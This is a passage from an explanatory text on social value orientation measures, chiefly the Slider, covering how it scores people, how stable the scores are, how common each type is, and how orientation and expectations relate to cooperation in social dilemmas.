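| Individualistic | −7.82° to 7.82° | −12.04° to 22.45° |
| Prosocial | 37.09° to 52.91° | 22.45° to 57.15° |
| Altruistic | 61.39° | above 57.15° |

A perfect individualist can score at most 7.82° and a perfect prosocial person at least 37.09°, and the midpoint between these scores is 22.45°. The individualistic range comes from item 1 and the prosocial range from item 5, where every split totals 150, so a person who only wants the largest total has no reason to prefer one split to another.

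The equality-seeker's score of 37.48° falls inside the range for someone maximising the total, and the 36.61° from a continuous slider is only about half a degree below that range, so the score can't reliably separate these two motives.

### The nine optional items

Murphy and colleagues added nine secondary items to separate people who seek equality from people who maximise the total. The lines all lie where both people get at least 50 points, and each crosses the diagonal of equal payoffs. One line runs from 100/50 to 70/100. An equality-seeker chooses about 81 each, for a total of 162.5, while someone maximising the total chooses 70/100, for a total of 170. On the mirror-image line, from 100/70 to 50/100, the equality-seeker again chooses about 81 each and the maximiser chooses 100/70.

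The researcher then measures the average distance of the person's answers from the most equal options and from the options with the largest total. The index is the first distance divided by the sum of the two. A score of 0 means that every answer was as equal as possible, and 1 means that every answer had the largest possible total. Three of the nine lines have a constant total, so answers on them can show a preference for equality but not for joint gain.

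The index is meaningful only for people who have already been classified as prosocial. An individualist would also choose 100/70 on the mirror-image line because it pays them the most, but this would make them look as if they were maximising the total. The software from Crosetto and colleagues therefore omits the index for anyone not classified as prosocial.

MacCoun and Polcz count this separation as an advantage of the Slider over the Ring. The Triple Dominance Measure can't make it either.

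### The Slider score is not the weight angle

A perfect altruist has a weight angle of 90° but a Slider score of only 61.39°. A score of 90° would require an average own payoff of 50, and the altruist's average is 70. This is because the option that gives the other person the most also gives the altruist 100 in item 2 and 85 in items 1 and 6.

The mismatch affects everyone else too. As in the dictator game, a person with fixed linear weights always chooses one end of a straight line of payoffs, and which end depends on whether their w is above a threshold. Moving from 100/50 to 85/85 in item 6 takes 15 points from the chooser and gives the other person 35. The chooser picks 85/85 if w is above 15/35, a weight angle of 23.2°.

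The other items work the same way. The answer switches at −23.2° on item 2, 0° on item 1, 22.4° on item 4, 45° on item 5 and 66.8° on item 3. All six answers, and therefore the score, stay the same between two neighbouring thresholds.

| Weight angle | Slider score | Type on the Slider |
|---|---|---|
| below −23.2° | −16.3° | Competitive |
| −23.2° to 0° | −7.8° | Individualistic |
| 0° to 22.4° | 7.8° | Individualistic |
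| 22.4° to 23.2° | 28.6° | Prosocial |
| 23.2° to 45° | 37.1° | Prosocial |
| 45° to 66.8° | 52.9° | Prosocial |
| above 66.8° | 61.4° | Altruistic |

A person with purely linear weights can get only these seven scores, unless they are exactly on a threshold. In practice there are only six, because a score of 28.6° requires a weight angle in a range less than one degree wide. That range exists only because the payoffs are rounded. Each item's threshold is halfway between the two orientations it connects, so choices on items 4 and 6 would both switch at 22.5° if the payoffs lay exactly on the circle.

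A higher weight angle never produces a lower Slider score, so the test puts people in the right order, but it gives very little information about how far apart they are. Murphy and colleagues describe 7.82°, the most common score in their sample, as corresponding to perfectly individualistic choices. A perfectly individualistic person does get this score, but a person with a weight angle of 22° makes the same six choices, even though that person would give up 40 points for somebody else to gain 100.

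Different thresholds also help explain why the tests disagree about types. Someone at 20° is prosocial on the Triple Dominance Measure, where the border is 16.7°, but individualistic on the Slider. Someone at −20° is competitive on the Triple Dominance Measure but individualistic on the Slider.

Liu and colleagues, who found far fewer competitors with the Slider, give a related explanation. Only items 1 and 2 offer a competitor anything different from what an individualist would choose. In the other four, the option with the highest payoff for oneself also gives the largest lead over the other person, or at least the smallest deficit. In item 1, people can lower the other's payoff without reducing their own, but a selfish person who is indifferent to the other might also do this. Only item 2 clearly separates the two types, and there a competitor has to give up 15 points to take 35 from the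 other. In most items of the Triple Dominance Measure, they give up 60 to take 200, which is a better rate.

### What the scores in between mean

Murphy and colleagues found scores spread over a wide range, not just at seven points, with clusters in the individualistic and prosocial regions. If people weigh outcomes linearly, almost no one should score between 8° and 37°. A score of 25° therefore needs some explanation other than a level of concern for others between that of a person at 8° and a person at 37°, and there are several possibilities.

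One is a preference that isn't linear. The person from the Ring example, who gives no weight to the other's payoff but dislikes inequality, would choose 68/58 in item 4, 100/50 in items 2 and 5, and 85/85 in the rest. Their score is 26.9°, so the Slider classes them as prosocial. People can also prefer the middle of a line if each extra point is worth less to them than the last.

Inconsistent answers can have the same effect. If the generous individualist from the scoring table gave away as much as possible in item 5, choosing 50/100, and answered the other five items as before, their score would rise from 7.8° to 22.5°, just over the prosocial border. The researcher couldn't tell from the score alone whether this was a slip, a one-off act of kindness or an attempt to balance selfish answers with a generous one.

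A person who ticks the middle option every time, perhaps to finish quickly, scores 22.9° and also counts as prosocial. Random answers average out near the same angle, which is close to the border between individualistic and prosocial, so they tend to be classified as one of those two and seldom as competitive or altruistic. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* (Bakker and Dijkstra, 2021) also found that the Slider classifies random responses unevenly.

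It therefore seems best to treat an intermediate score as a summary of how generous six particular answers were. One person with a score near 25° might have given five selfish answers and a very generous one, while another with the same score might have given six moderate answers. These patterns suggest different motives.

### Mixing up the two scales

People sometimes apply the Slider cut-offs to weight angles because both scales use degrees and the same names for the types, but this misclassifies some agents. For example, an artificial agent with a weight angle of 60° would be called altruistic because 60° is above the 57.15° cut-off, but it would score 52.9° on the Slider test, which is prosocial. An agent at −15° would be called competitive by the −12.04° cut-off, but its Slider score would be −7.8°, which is individualistic. To match the Slider's classifications, the borders for weight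 angles would have to be about −23°, 22° and 67°.

The prosocial border is almost the same on both scales, which makes the mistake easy to miss. It is 22.5° on the weight scale, halfway between 0° and 45°, and 22.45° on the Slider, halfway between 7.82° and 37.09°. The borders nearly match only because the Slider raises the individualist's angle by about as much as it lowers the prosocial person's.

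The opposite mistake is to read a Slider score as a weight angle. Crosetto and colleagues' software does this when it calculates the weight on the other's payoff as tan(Slider score). In their example, a respondent who scores 22.8° is given a weight of 0.42. But a person whose weight was really 0.42 would take 50/100 in item 4 and 100/50 in item 6, and would score 28.6°. The conversion gives a perfect altruist a weight of 1.83, although this person would give up any amount of their own payoff. It gives the equality-seeker a weight of 0.77, although this person doesn't want the other to have more for its own sake.

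A researcher who needs a weight for an economic model can get one from the individual answers instead. If someone takes 85/85 in item 6 but 100/50 in item 5, their w is between 0.43 and 1, provided their other answers are consistent with that range. The range is wide, but the six items can't narrow it because none has a threshold between those two values.

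## How stable the scores are and how common each type is

Van Lange and colleagues defined social value orientation as a stable preference, so someone who takes a test twice should get about the same result. Researchers usually check this with a retest correlation. A correlation of 1 means the second scores line up perfectly with the first, and 0 means the first scores don't help predict the second.

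### Taking the same test twice

When Murphy and colleagues introduced the Slider, they recruited 56 people at a European university for three sessions, each a week apart. Participants took the Triple Dominance Measure in sessions 1 and 2, the Slider in sessions 2 and 3, and the Ring in sessions 1 and 3. The gap between test and retest was two weeks for the Ring and one week for the other two measures.

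On the Slider, 41 of the 46 people who took it twice (89%) got the same type both times, and their scores correlated at .915. On the Ring, 68% of 44 people got the same type, and their scores correlated at .599. On the Triple Dominance Measure, which doesn't give a continuous score, 32 of 46 people (70%) got the same result.

That last figure makes the Triple Dominance Measure look less stable than it was. Ten people gave answers too mixed to get a type in session 1, and nine of them got one a week later. Of the 35 people who got a type both times, 31 (89%) got the same one, which matches the rate on the Slider. The measure's main problem in this sample was that it left many people without a type in session 1.

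With only 46 people tested, the Slider's true retest correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .85 to .95, and later studies have mostly found lower correlations. The largest short-term retest, by Höglinger and Wehrli (2017), had 872 participants. Bakker and Dijkstra waited three months between tests in *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*. Hu and Mai (2021) emailed their 59 Chinese participants a year later for *Social value orientation modulates fairness processing during social decision-making*, and 51 took the test again. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) retested German students for *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*. De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022) tested Dutch adults every month for six months for *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider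 measure*.

| Slider retest | Gap | People | Correlation | Same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 1 week | 46 | .92 | 89% |
| Höglinger and Wehrli | 1 week | 872 | .79 | 86% |
| Böhm and colleagues | 2 weeks | 156 | .66 | 83% |
| de Matos Fernandes and colleagues | 1 month | about 300 to 340 | .75 to .84 | 83% to 91% |
| Bakker and Dijkstra | 3 months | 86 | .60 | 78% |
| Hu and Mai | 1 year | 51 | .89 | 90% |

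The correlations don't fall steadily as the gap between tests gets longer. The one-year figure is among the highest, although it comes from a small group of students at one university. Differences between samples and procedures seem to matter more than the passage of time, at least up to a year.

Bakker and Dijkstra also compared the three tests more fairly, because they used the same three-month gap for all of them. Over that time, 78% of people kept their type on the Slider, 71% on the Ring and 67% on the Triple Dominance Measure. The Slider was still the most stable, but by a much smaller margin than in the 2011 study.

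### Six months in the Netherlands

The Dutch study is the most informative of these because it has six measurements per person and a sample drawn from the population register. It began with 495 people in January 2021, and 150 had dropped out by June. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues excluded about 14% of the responses as inconsistent, because they fitted no ranking of the orientations or because the person's average allocation was too close to 50/50, as it is when someone ticks the middle option every time.

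Among the 230 people who took part in all six months, the intraclass correlation was .78. This means that lasting differences between people accounted for roughly 78% of the variation in scores, and changes within the same person for the rest. In nearly half of the month-to-month comparisons, a person's score moved by less than 1°, while in about 8% it moved by more than 13.6°. (The paper reports 55% for the small changes. But it counts 1,380 comparisons, when 230 people can supply only 1,150, and appears to have included everyone's first month as a change of zero. The figures here leave those out.)

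About 12% of people changed type in an average month. People whose scores were near the 22.45° border were more likely to switch, as one would expect if small changes in their answers could move them across it.

The monthly design can also help separate two reasons for an imperfect correlation. Correlations should fall as the gap between months grows if people's orientations are slowly drifting, but stay level if orientations are fixed and the test is noisy. The January scores suggest drift, as they correlate at .75 with February and only .66 with June. But the March scores have nearly level correlations of .82 with April, .83 with May and .81 with June.

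The January answers therefore look unusually noisy, perhaps because some people were still working out what the task was. The researchers excluded 80 responses that month, compared with 37 in June. Alternatively, respondents may have settled into a habit of answering the same six questions the same way, which would raise the later correlations without making their underlying preferences steadier.

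### What a retest correlation can miss

The retest correlation can be high even when the weights behind the scores change, because the Slider gives the same score across wide ranges of weights. A person whose w fell from 0.9 to 0.5 could repeat all six answers exactly, even though they would now give up only about half as much to benefit the other person.

Stricter screening makes this problem worse. When de Matos Fernandes and colleagues kept only the most consistent answers, the intraclass correlation rose from .78 to .90, but they lost 36% of all responses. People who always choose the ends of the lines pass this screening easily, and they can get only a handful of different scores.

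Correlations are also unaffected by changes that everyone shares. If every Dutch respondent had become 10° less prosocial between January and June, the correlation would have been the same. No shift that large occurred, because the averages stayed between 27.3° and 29.4° throughout.

The most important limit is that these studies repeated the same questions under nearly the same conditions. In most of them, the other person was an anonymous stranger both times. The studies show that people treat a stranger in much the same way from month to month, but not whether they would treat a friend or a rival similarly.

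### How common each type is

Averaged over all tests and sessions, about 59% of the participants in the 2011 study were prosocial, 35% were individualistic and 3% were competitive. Liu and colleagues give typical ranges of 50% to 60% for prosocials, 20% to 30% for individualists and 5% to 10% for competitors. (These don't add up to 100% because the Triple Dominance Measure commonly leaves a tenth or more of respondents without a type.)

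Prosocials were more common in two online samples that Nowakowska and Rönnlund (2023) described in *Future of nature, our future*. They recruited 150 Poles and 151 Swedes through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

| Sample | Test | Prosocial | Individualistic | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly students, 31 countries and regions | Triple Dominance | 53.9% | 32.4% | 13.7% |
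| The same people, plus those without a Triple Dominance type | Slider | 55.8% | 41.6% | 2.7% |
| Dutch adults, January 2021 | Slider | 66.8% | 32.5% | 0.2% |
| Polish adults online | Slider | 77.3% | 22.0% | 0% |
| Swedish adults online | Slider | 83.4% | 13.9% | 1.3% |

The Dutch figures are the best guide to a general population, because the Polish and Swedish respondents were volunteers who used one website. Some samples are much less prosocial. In Hu and Mai's study, 30 of the 59 students were proself. The share varies too much on a single test to treat "two-thirds prosocial" as a fact about people in general.

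Careless answers also affect the share of people assigned to each type. Bakker and Dijkstra confirmed that the Slider seldom classifies random answers as competitive. On the Triple Dominance Measure, a person choosing at random has about an 87% chance of being left unclassified and only a 4% chance of being classified as competitive. Random answering therefore tends to make the Slider undercount competitors, but it can't explain why the Triple Dominance Measure finds so many.

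### The missing competitors

The first two rows of the table come from Liu and colleagues, who had 8,021 people take both the Triple Dominance Measure and the Slider. The Triple Dominance Measure classed 913 of them as competitors, and the Slider classed 213. The types matched for 69.6% of the 6,672 people who got a type on both tests. The researchers estimate that even if the tests measured exactly the same thing, the types would match only about 80% of the time, because neither test gives perfectly stable results.

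Competitors account for over a third of the mismatches. Of the 913 people classed as competitive on the Triple Dominance Measure, 738 were classed as a different type on the Slider. Most of the remaining mismatches were between the prosocial and individualistic types, in roughly equal numbers each way (606 and 647), so they barely changed the overall shares.

Much of this is because few Slider items separate competitors from individualists. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing answers to each Slider item across the Triple Dominance types. Competitors and individualists gave similar answers on items 5 and 6, which don't separate the two types, but on item 2, which does, competitors answered differently from everyone else.

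But the items can't be the whole explanation. A competitor should always give the other person as little as possible in item 1, where doing so doesn't reduce their own payoff, but some people the Triple Dominance Measure had classed as competitive were generous on that item. Liu and colleagues suggest that the response format may matter. A slider might discourage people from expressing rivalry, or a ready-made competitive option might encourage it.

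They favour the idea that the Slider misses real competitors, because competitors also differ from individualists on other measures. In one task, respondents chose a product, such as a baseball cap, from a set in which only one was a different colour. Competitors were more likely than individualists to take the unique one, which left the next person no choice of colour. They also reported less trust in others. These results are good evidence that the competitive group differs from individualists on average, but they don't show how many of the 913 are really competitive, because a strongly competitive minority could produce the same averages.

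Their evidence that competitive options make other people more selfish is weaker. They report that individualists behaved more individualistically in item 4, which has a competitive option, than in item 5. But an individualist who always takes the most points chooses 85/15 in item 4 and 100/50 in item 5. These choices have angles of −45° and 0° when measured from 50/50, so the apparent change can arise without any change in motive.

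Results vary by country as well as by test. On the Triple Dominance Measure, the share of competitors ranged from 3.3% in Sweden and 3.8% in Belgium to 22.5% in Argentina and 31.0% in South Africa, and it was almost a fifth in the United States. The two tests agreed least in South Africa (48%) and most in Switzerland (81%), where only 4.9% were competitive. A researcher who used the Slider in northern Europe could easily conclude that competitors are almost absent there. The samples were mostly students, so the figures may not hold for whole populations.

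### Trait or state?

A trait lasts across situations, while a state depends on the circumstances and can pass quickly. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues conclude that their results support calling social value orientation a personality trait. Other researchers have found that the same person's answers can change with the setting, and some who estimate orientations from how people drive allow a person's orientation to change within seconds.

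The most direct test of the setting is by Greiff, Ackermann and Murphy (2018), in *Playing a Game or Making a Decision*. The same 192 people answered four versions of the Slider, with five options per item instead of nine:

- The respondent knows that they will decide and that the other person can only receive.
- Both people choose, and chance decides whose choices count.
- Both people's choices count, so each also receives points from the other.
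- The payoffs are the same as in the previous version, but a 5 × 5 table shows the combined result of every pair of choices.

Someone with fixed linear weights should answer all four versions the same way. The average score hardly changed, staying between 17.3° and 18.8°, but individual scores moved a lot in both directions. Only 37 people had scores that stayed within 5° across the versions.

Some of that movement must be noise, and comparing the versions suggests how much. A person's score differed by about 9° on average between any two of the first three versions, and by 12° to 14° between the table and any of the others. The extra few degrees are probably not noise, since the noise should be similar in every comparison. They also can't come from the payoffs, which are identical in the last two versions. Perhaps the table leads people to think about what the other person will do, as in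 an ordinary game.

Greiff and colleagues argue that even the smaller differences are too large to be measurement error, because the Slider's retest correlations are high. The retests that found correlations of .60 and .66 make this argument less convincing.

The evidence on whether real payment changes scores is mixed. Half of the participants answered the first version for real payment and averaged 16.5°, compared with 19.5° for those who answered hypothetically. The paid group was therefore less prosocial on average, but with 96 people in each group the difference could easily be chance. Payment might instead affect stability. In a study of Argentine students by Reyna and colleagues (2018), the one-week correlation was .75 without payment and only .35 with it. But Murphy and colleagues used real payments, through a lottery, and obtained the highest correlation of any study. Payment alone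 therefore can't explain the .35 correlation, which comes from just 62 people.

Recent experience may matter more. In his doctoral thesis (2014), Ackermann gave people the Slider immediately before and after a ten-round public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Some scores shifted, and what happened in each person's game explained the shifts very well. Measurement noise would not follow events in the game. This is good evidence that scores have a temporary component, although the thesis doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

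A person may also have more than one orientation at once, depending on which group the other person belongs to. To study this, Böhm and colleagues used two versions of the Slider. In the standard one, respondents divided points between themselves and an unknown member of their own group. In the other, they received nothing and divided the points between a member of their own group and a member of another group. Removing the respondent's own payoff solves a problem with earlier methods, in which a completely selfish person gives everybody as little as possible and so seems to treat all groups equally.

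Across five studies, at least 43% of the responses put a member of the person's own group first and gave little weight to the outsider. Many of the people who responded this way were prosocial on the standard version of the measure, so a single weight on "the other" can't describe how they treat both groups. The strength of the preference also varied with the outside group involved, which the researchers had not expected.

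These group preferences were also fairly stable. Over two weeks, the scores correlated at .58, not far below the .66 for the standard version, and 79.5% of people kept the same type. Someone could therefore have one lasting weight for colleagues and another for rivals, and their behaviour would change depending on the partner even if those weights stayed the same. On this view, how a person's weights vary between partners is part of the trait. Testing this would mean asking the same people about several partners, and asking them again months later.

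## How well orientation predicts cooperation, and what expectations add

People with a more prosocial orientation cooperate more in social dilemmas, as we would expect if they bring the same concern for others to a dilemma as to a test of social value orientation. But the relationship is modest, and cooperation is more closely related to people's expectations about others.

### How strong the relationship is

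Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined the results of 82 studies and found an average correlation of .30 between orientation and cooperation. The correlation was .39 when researchers didn't pay participants and .23 when they did.

When the points are imaginary, people who like to think of themselves as generous can give points away on the test and cooperate in the game without losing anything. The lower figure is therefore probably the better guide to cooperation that requires giving something up, although the paid and unpaid studies may have differed in other ways too.

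The type of dilemma made a smaller difference. The correlation was .29 in games where people decide how much to give and .22 in games where they decide how much to take. Balliet and colleagues also expected orientation to predict cooperation better in single-round games than in repeated ones, where even selfish players have a reason to cooperate, but found no such difference.

Results with the Slider are similar. Murphy and colleagues had 100 people take it, then play a single anonymous round of the prisoner's dilemma, with real payments decided by lottery. Scores correlated with cooperation at .239, almost exactly the average for paid studies. But with only 100 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about .04 to .42.

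These correlations are small, but those for other personality traits are generally no larger. In *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of 51 traits and six economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game. The average correlation between a trait and prosocial behaviour ranged from −.18 to .26. A correlation of .23 is near the top of that range.

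### Predicting what one person will do

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Orientation therefore accounts for 9% of the variation in cooperation if the correlation is .30, and about 5% if it is .23.

Suppose half of a group is prosocial and half is proself, and half of the whole group cooperates. With a correlation of .30, 65% of the prosocial people and 35% of the proself people would cooperate. If you guessed that every prosocial person cooperates and every proself person defects, you would be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

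Even this advantage can disappear when most people do the same thing. If 70% of the group cooperated, the same correlation would mean that about 84% of prosocials and 56% of proselfs did so. Your best guess would then be that any given person cooperates, whatever their orientation. Orientation would still be useful for comparing groups, since a team of prosocials would contain far fewer defectors than a team of proselfs.

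The correlation between orientation and cooperation is weak partly because both measures are noisy. According to Thielmann and colleagues, behaviour in the same game has a retest correlation of about .70 to .80. The largest short-term retest of the Slider found .79. With that much noise, a true correlation of .30 would show up as about .23, so better measurement would raise the observed correlation only a little.

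People's choices in two different games correlate at only about .40. By comparison, the correlation of .23 to .30 between orientation and cooperation is more respectable for a short test that involves no other player.

Orientation probably predicts cooperation better for people with extreme scores. In *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues combined experiments with 5,232 participants. Highly prosocial people cooperated quickly and highly individualistic people defected quickly, while those with weaker preferences took longer and made less extreme choices.

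### Does the test resemble the game too closely?

Part of the correlation might arise because the tests and the games are so similar. In the giving game from earlier, where you can lose 1 point so that the other player gains 3, the decision to cooperate is a decomposed game, so people may only be repeating the answer they gave on the test.

Some early studies had no separate test of orientation. Researchers asked people whether they wanted to pursue a cooperative or a competitive goal in the dilemma itself, and classified them by their answer. Pletzer and colleagues excluded 15 such studies from their main analysis of what people expect others to do. In the other 33 studies, prosocials' expectations of cooperation were 0.405 standard deviations higher than proselfs'. Adding the 15 studies raised the difference to 0.644, and the simple average for those 15 alone is about 1.3. These figures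 are for expectations, but overlap between the test and the game could inflate the correlation between orientation and cooperation in the same way.

People are less likely to match their answers deliberately when the test and the game are separated in time. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, gave students the Slider more than a week before they played 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma for money. Among the 72 students whose data they kept, scores correlated at .36 with cooperation in the 50 rounds where players knew nothing about the other player's move. This is higher than the .239 from Murphy and colleagues' single round, perhaps because averaging over 50 rounds removes much of the noise in a single choice.

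Orientation is also related to behaviour that does not resemble dividing points. Pletzer and colleagues cite studies in which prosocial people gave more to good causes, volunteered more and acted in more environmentally friendly ways. So the resemblance between orientation measures and laboratory games may well inflate the correlations between them, but it is unlikely to account for all of them.

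### A goal and an expectation

Orientation leaves most of the variation in cooperation unexplained, possibly because expectations also matter. In their 1977 goal/expectation theory, the psychologists Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel proposed that people cooperate only if they have a cooperative goal and expect the other person to cooperate too.

According to the theory, a player who lacks either the goal or the expectation will defect. This applies to a prosocial player who is sure that the other will defect, and to a selfish player who is sure that the other will cooperate.

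Bogaert, Boone and Declerck (2008) built their review, *Social value orientation and cooperation in social dilemmas*, around this theory. They argue that prosocial people already have a cooperative goal but need some sign that they can trust the other person, while proself people need an outside incentive that makes cooperating serve their own interests.

An experiment by Kuhlman and Marshello (1975) fits this account well. Prosocial players cooperated at a high rate over many rounds unless their partner always defected. Individualists cooperated only with a partner who played tit-for-tat, copying their previous move. Defecting against such a partner brings a defection in return, so individualists had a selfish reason to cooperate. Competitors defected against every type of partner.

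In a single-round game, nobody can reward or punish you later. In that case, the theory predicts that prosocial people will cooperate more when they expect others to cooperate, but that expectations will make no difference to proself people.

Expectations might also partly explain why prosocials cooperate more. A prosocial orientation may make people more optimistic about others, and that optimism may make them more willing to cooperate. Both ideas could be true, and Pletzer and colleagues tested them.

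### How much of the relationship runs through expectations

Pletzer and colleagues calculated three average correlations across studies in which people said how much cooperation they expected, usually from the particular people they were playing with.

| | Studies | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and cooperation | 39 | 5,521 | .317 |
| Expectations and cooperation | 34 | 4,932 | .626 |
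| Orientation and expectations | 32 | 4,689 | .207 |

The three correlations imply that, among people with the same orientation, the relationship between expectations and cooperation is about .586. Multiplying this by .207, the correlation between orientation and expectations, gives .121. This is the part of the .317 correlation between orientation and cooperation that runs through expectations, a little under two-fifths. The remaining .196 is a direct relationship between orientation and cooperation.

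Based on the same correlations, orientation alone accounts for about 10% of the variation in cooperation, expectations alone for about 39%, and the two together for about 43%. If you already know what somebody expects, learning their orientation improves your prediction only slightly.

### Proself people respond to expectations too

In ten of the studies, Pletzer and colleagues could analyze prosocials and proselfs separately. Expectations correlated with cooperation at .684 among prosocials and .581 among proselfs. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the correlation for proselfs is far from the zero that the theory predicts.

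The correlation for proselfs was higher in single-round games (.650) than in repeated ones (.439), though with five studies of each kind, this isn't strong evidence of a difference. The result doesn't support one possible explanation, that selfish people cooperate with cooperators because it benefits them in the long run, since that reason applies only in repeated games.

Another explanation is that many people classed as proself aren't purely selfish. The individualistic group can include people who care a little about others or dislike unequal outcomes, and disliking inequality can be enough to make someone cooperate with a cooperator. The theory might therefore be right about people with no cooperative goal but wrong about the much larger group that researchers call proself.

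How much expectations matter also depends on how sharply the players' interests conflict. Researchers often measure this conflict with an index of cooperation, (R − P)/(T − S), which is the gain from mutual cooperation divided by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. A lower value means more conflict. The index is 0.4 for the 5-3-1-0 game.

Balliet and Van Lange (2012), in *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, combined 212 results on trust, counting both expectations about a particular partner and a general tendency to trust people. Trust was more closely related to cooperation in games with more conflict. They too found no difference in this relationship between single-round and repeated games, which is further evidence that cooperating with people you trust isn't just a long-term strategy.

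### Do expectations cause cooperation?

Pletzer and colleagues assume in their calculation that orientation affects expectations and that expectations affect cooperation. They acknowledge that the model would fit the three correlations equally well with the variables rearranged, so the correlations can't confirm that order. For example, people might decide to defect for selfish reasons and then justify it by saying they expected the other person to defect.

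Pletzer and colleagues give two reasons for preferring their order. The first is that, in 104 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, the correlation between expectations and cooperation was the same whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice. If people were making up expectations to justify their choices, the correlation should have been stronger when researchers asked afterwards. But this argument is not very strong, since people may know what they will do before anyone asks what they expect.

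Their better reason is that in some experiments, cooperation changed when researchers changed what people expected. This shows that expectations can affect cooperation, but not that they produce the whole .626 correlation.

Xin and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of the size of the effect. In 50 of the 150 rounds, they told players that the other person had defected, in 50 that the other had cooperated, and in 50 nothing. (The other players did not really exist.)

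| What players knew about the other's move | Cooperation rate | Correlation with Slider score |
|---|---|---|
| The other had defected | 19.9% | .28 |
| The other had cooperated | 30.1% | .28 |
| Nothing | 35.9% | .36 |

Players cooperated more with cooperators than with defectors, so beliefs about the other's move affect behaviour. A fixed weight on the other's payoff can't explain this difference, because with the average payoffs in these games it would lead players to cooperate slightly more with defectors.

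However, the difference is only about 10 percentage points, which amounts to a correlation of about .12 across single choices, far below .626. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, because one compares the same people in different rounds and the other compares different people. Playing 150 rounds against strangers may also have made players pay less attention to each move. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that some of the .626 correlation has another source.

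The players cooperated most when they didn't know the other player's move. This is odd because someone who would defect against either a cooperator or a defector has no obvious reason to cooperate when they don't know which they are facing. Psychologists call this the disjunction effect. One explanation is that people who don't know the other's move fail to think through both cases.

Alternatively, people may treat their own choice as a clue to what the other player will do. They might feel that if they cooperate, somebody like them probably will too. That reasoning stops working once they know the other's move, which would explain why cooperation falls. If so, some of people's expectations in ordinary games come from their choices. Xin and colleagues didn't ask players what they expected, so their results can't show whether this is right.

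The last column of the table is easier to interpret because players already know the other's move and have nothing to guess. Orientation still correlates with cooperation at .28, which is good evidence that it affects cooperation separately from any effect on expectations.

### Why prosocial people expect more cooperation

Prosocial people expect more cooperation than proself people do, by 0.405 standard deviations on average. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen prosocial person would expect more cooperation than a randomly chosen proself person about 61% of the time. There are two main explanations for this difference.

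Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski proposed the triangle hypothesis in 1970. They argued that people learn what to expect from their own experiences, which their behaviour has helped to create. A competitive person defects against everyone, so even cooperative partners start defecting in self-defence, and the competitive person concludes that everyone is competitive. A cooperative person gives others a chance to cooperate and learns to expect that some will and some won't. If you plot people's own orientations against the orientations they expect in others, the points form a triangle, spread out at the cooperative end and narrow at the competitive end.

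The other explanation is projection. People who know little about a stranger may assume that the stranger is like them, so prosocials expect prosocials, individualists expect individualists and competitors expect competitors. This can be reasonable, because if you know nothing else about a population, your own preferences are some evidence about it.

In a variation called the cone model, individualists project their own motives onto others the most. Most people already believe that others are largely selfish, and individualists' own motives reinforce that belief, so their expectations of others should be the most uniform.

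Pletzer and colleagues found that prosocials expected more cooperation than individualists did (by 0.402 standard deviations) and more than competitors did (by 0.481). Individualists and competitors barely differed (−0.022), but this estimate is imprecise because competitors are rare.

This doesn't distinguish between the explanations. Under the triangle hypothesis, individualists and competitors both expect competition because that is what they have experienced. Under projection, each group expects others to share its own orientation, and either kind of opponent would defect in a typical social dilemma.

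Decomposed games can separate individualists from competitors, because each type prefers a different option. Kuhlman and Wimberley (1976) asked people what others would choose in such games, and individualists' expectations differed from competitors'. This favours the view that people project their own preferences onto others. Aksoy and Weesie (2012) also examined how much people thought others varied, and found that individualists expected the least variation. Under the triangle hypothesis, competitors should expect the least, so Pletzer and colleagues consider the result convincing support for the cone model.

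Projection makes it harder to tell whether expectations affect cooperation, though. If people base their expectations on their own preferences, those preferences could produce both the expectations and the cooperation, so the two could correlate even if expectations had no effect. Measuring orientation should help, but a short test measures preferences imperfectly, so some of their influence would still look like an effect of expectations.

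### Conditional cooperation in public goods games

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of an endowment to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members. In a group of four with a pot that doubles, you lose a net half point for each point you contribute, and the other three gain 1.5 points between them. These amounts are the same whatever the others contribute, so if you gave fixed linear weights to your own and others' outcomes, your contribution would not depend on what you expected them to contribute.

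Many people contribute more when others do. Fischbacher and colleagues (2001) used the strategy method, asking participants how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About 50% were conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose steadily with those of others. About 30% contributed nothing whatever the others contributed, and about 14% matched the others up to roughly half the endowment and then contributed less as the others contributed more.

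The conditional cooperators tended to give slightly less than the others gave on average. Fischbacher and Gächter later argued that this shortfall explains why contributions usually decline over repeated rounds.

Suppose everyone has 20 points per round, at first expects the others to contribute 10 on average, and always contributes 90% of what they expect. In the first round everyone gives 9, which is less than the others expected. If each person's new expectation is halfway between their old one and what they saw, they expect 9.5 in the second round and give 8.55. By round ten they give about 5.7. Contributions fall even though nobody has become more selfish. The decline doesn't require any free riders, although they would speed it up.

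In *Explaining Cooperative Behavior in Public Goods Games*, Ackermann and Murphy (2019) measured preferences and beliefs in the same people. Participants took a test of social value orientation, used the strategy method, and then played a single-round game and a repeated game with the same partners. They also reported what they expected others to contribute and what orientations they thought others had.

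In Ackermann and Murphy's study, preferences and beliefs together explained more than 50% of the variation in contributions, in both the single-round and the repeated game. That is far more than orientation alone explained in any of the meta-analyses. It is also somewhat more than the 43% implied by Pletzer and colleagues' averages, perhaps because Ackermann and Murphy measured preferences in more than one way. The same doubt about causes applies, however, because participants' beliefs may partly reflect what they had already decided to contribute.

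Several of their other findings help to narrow down what people are responding to:

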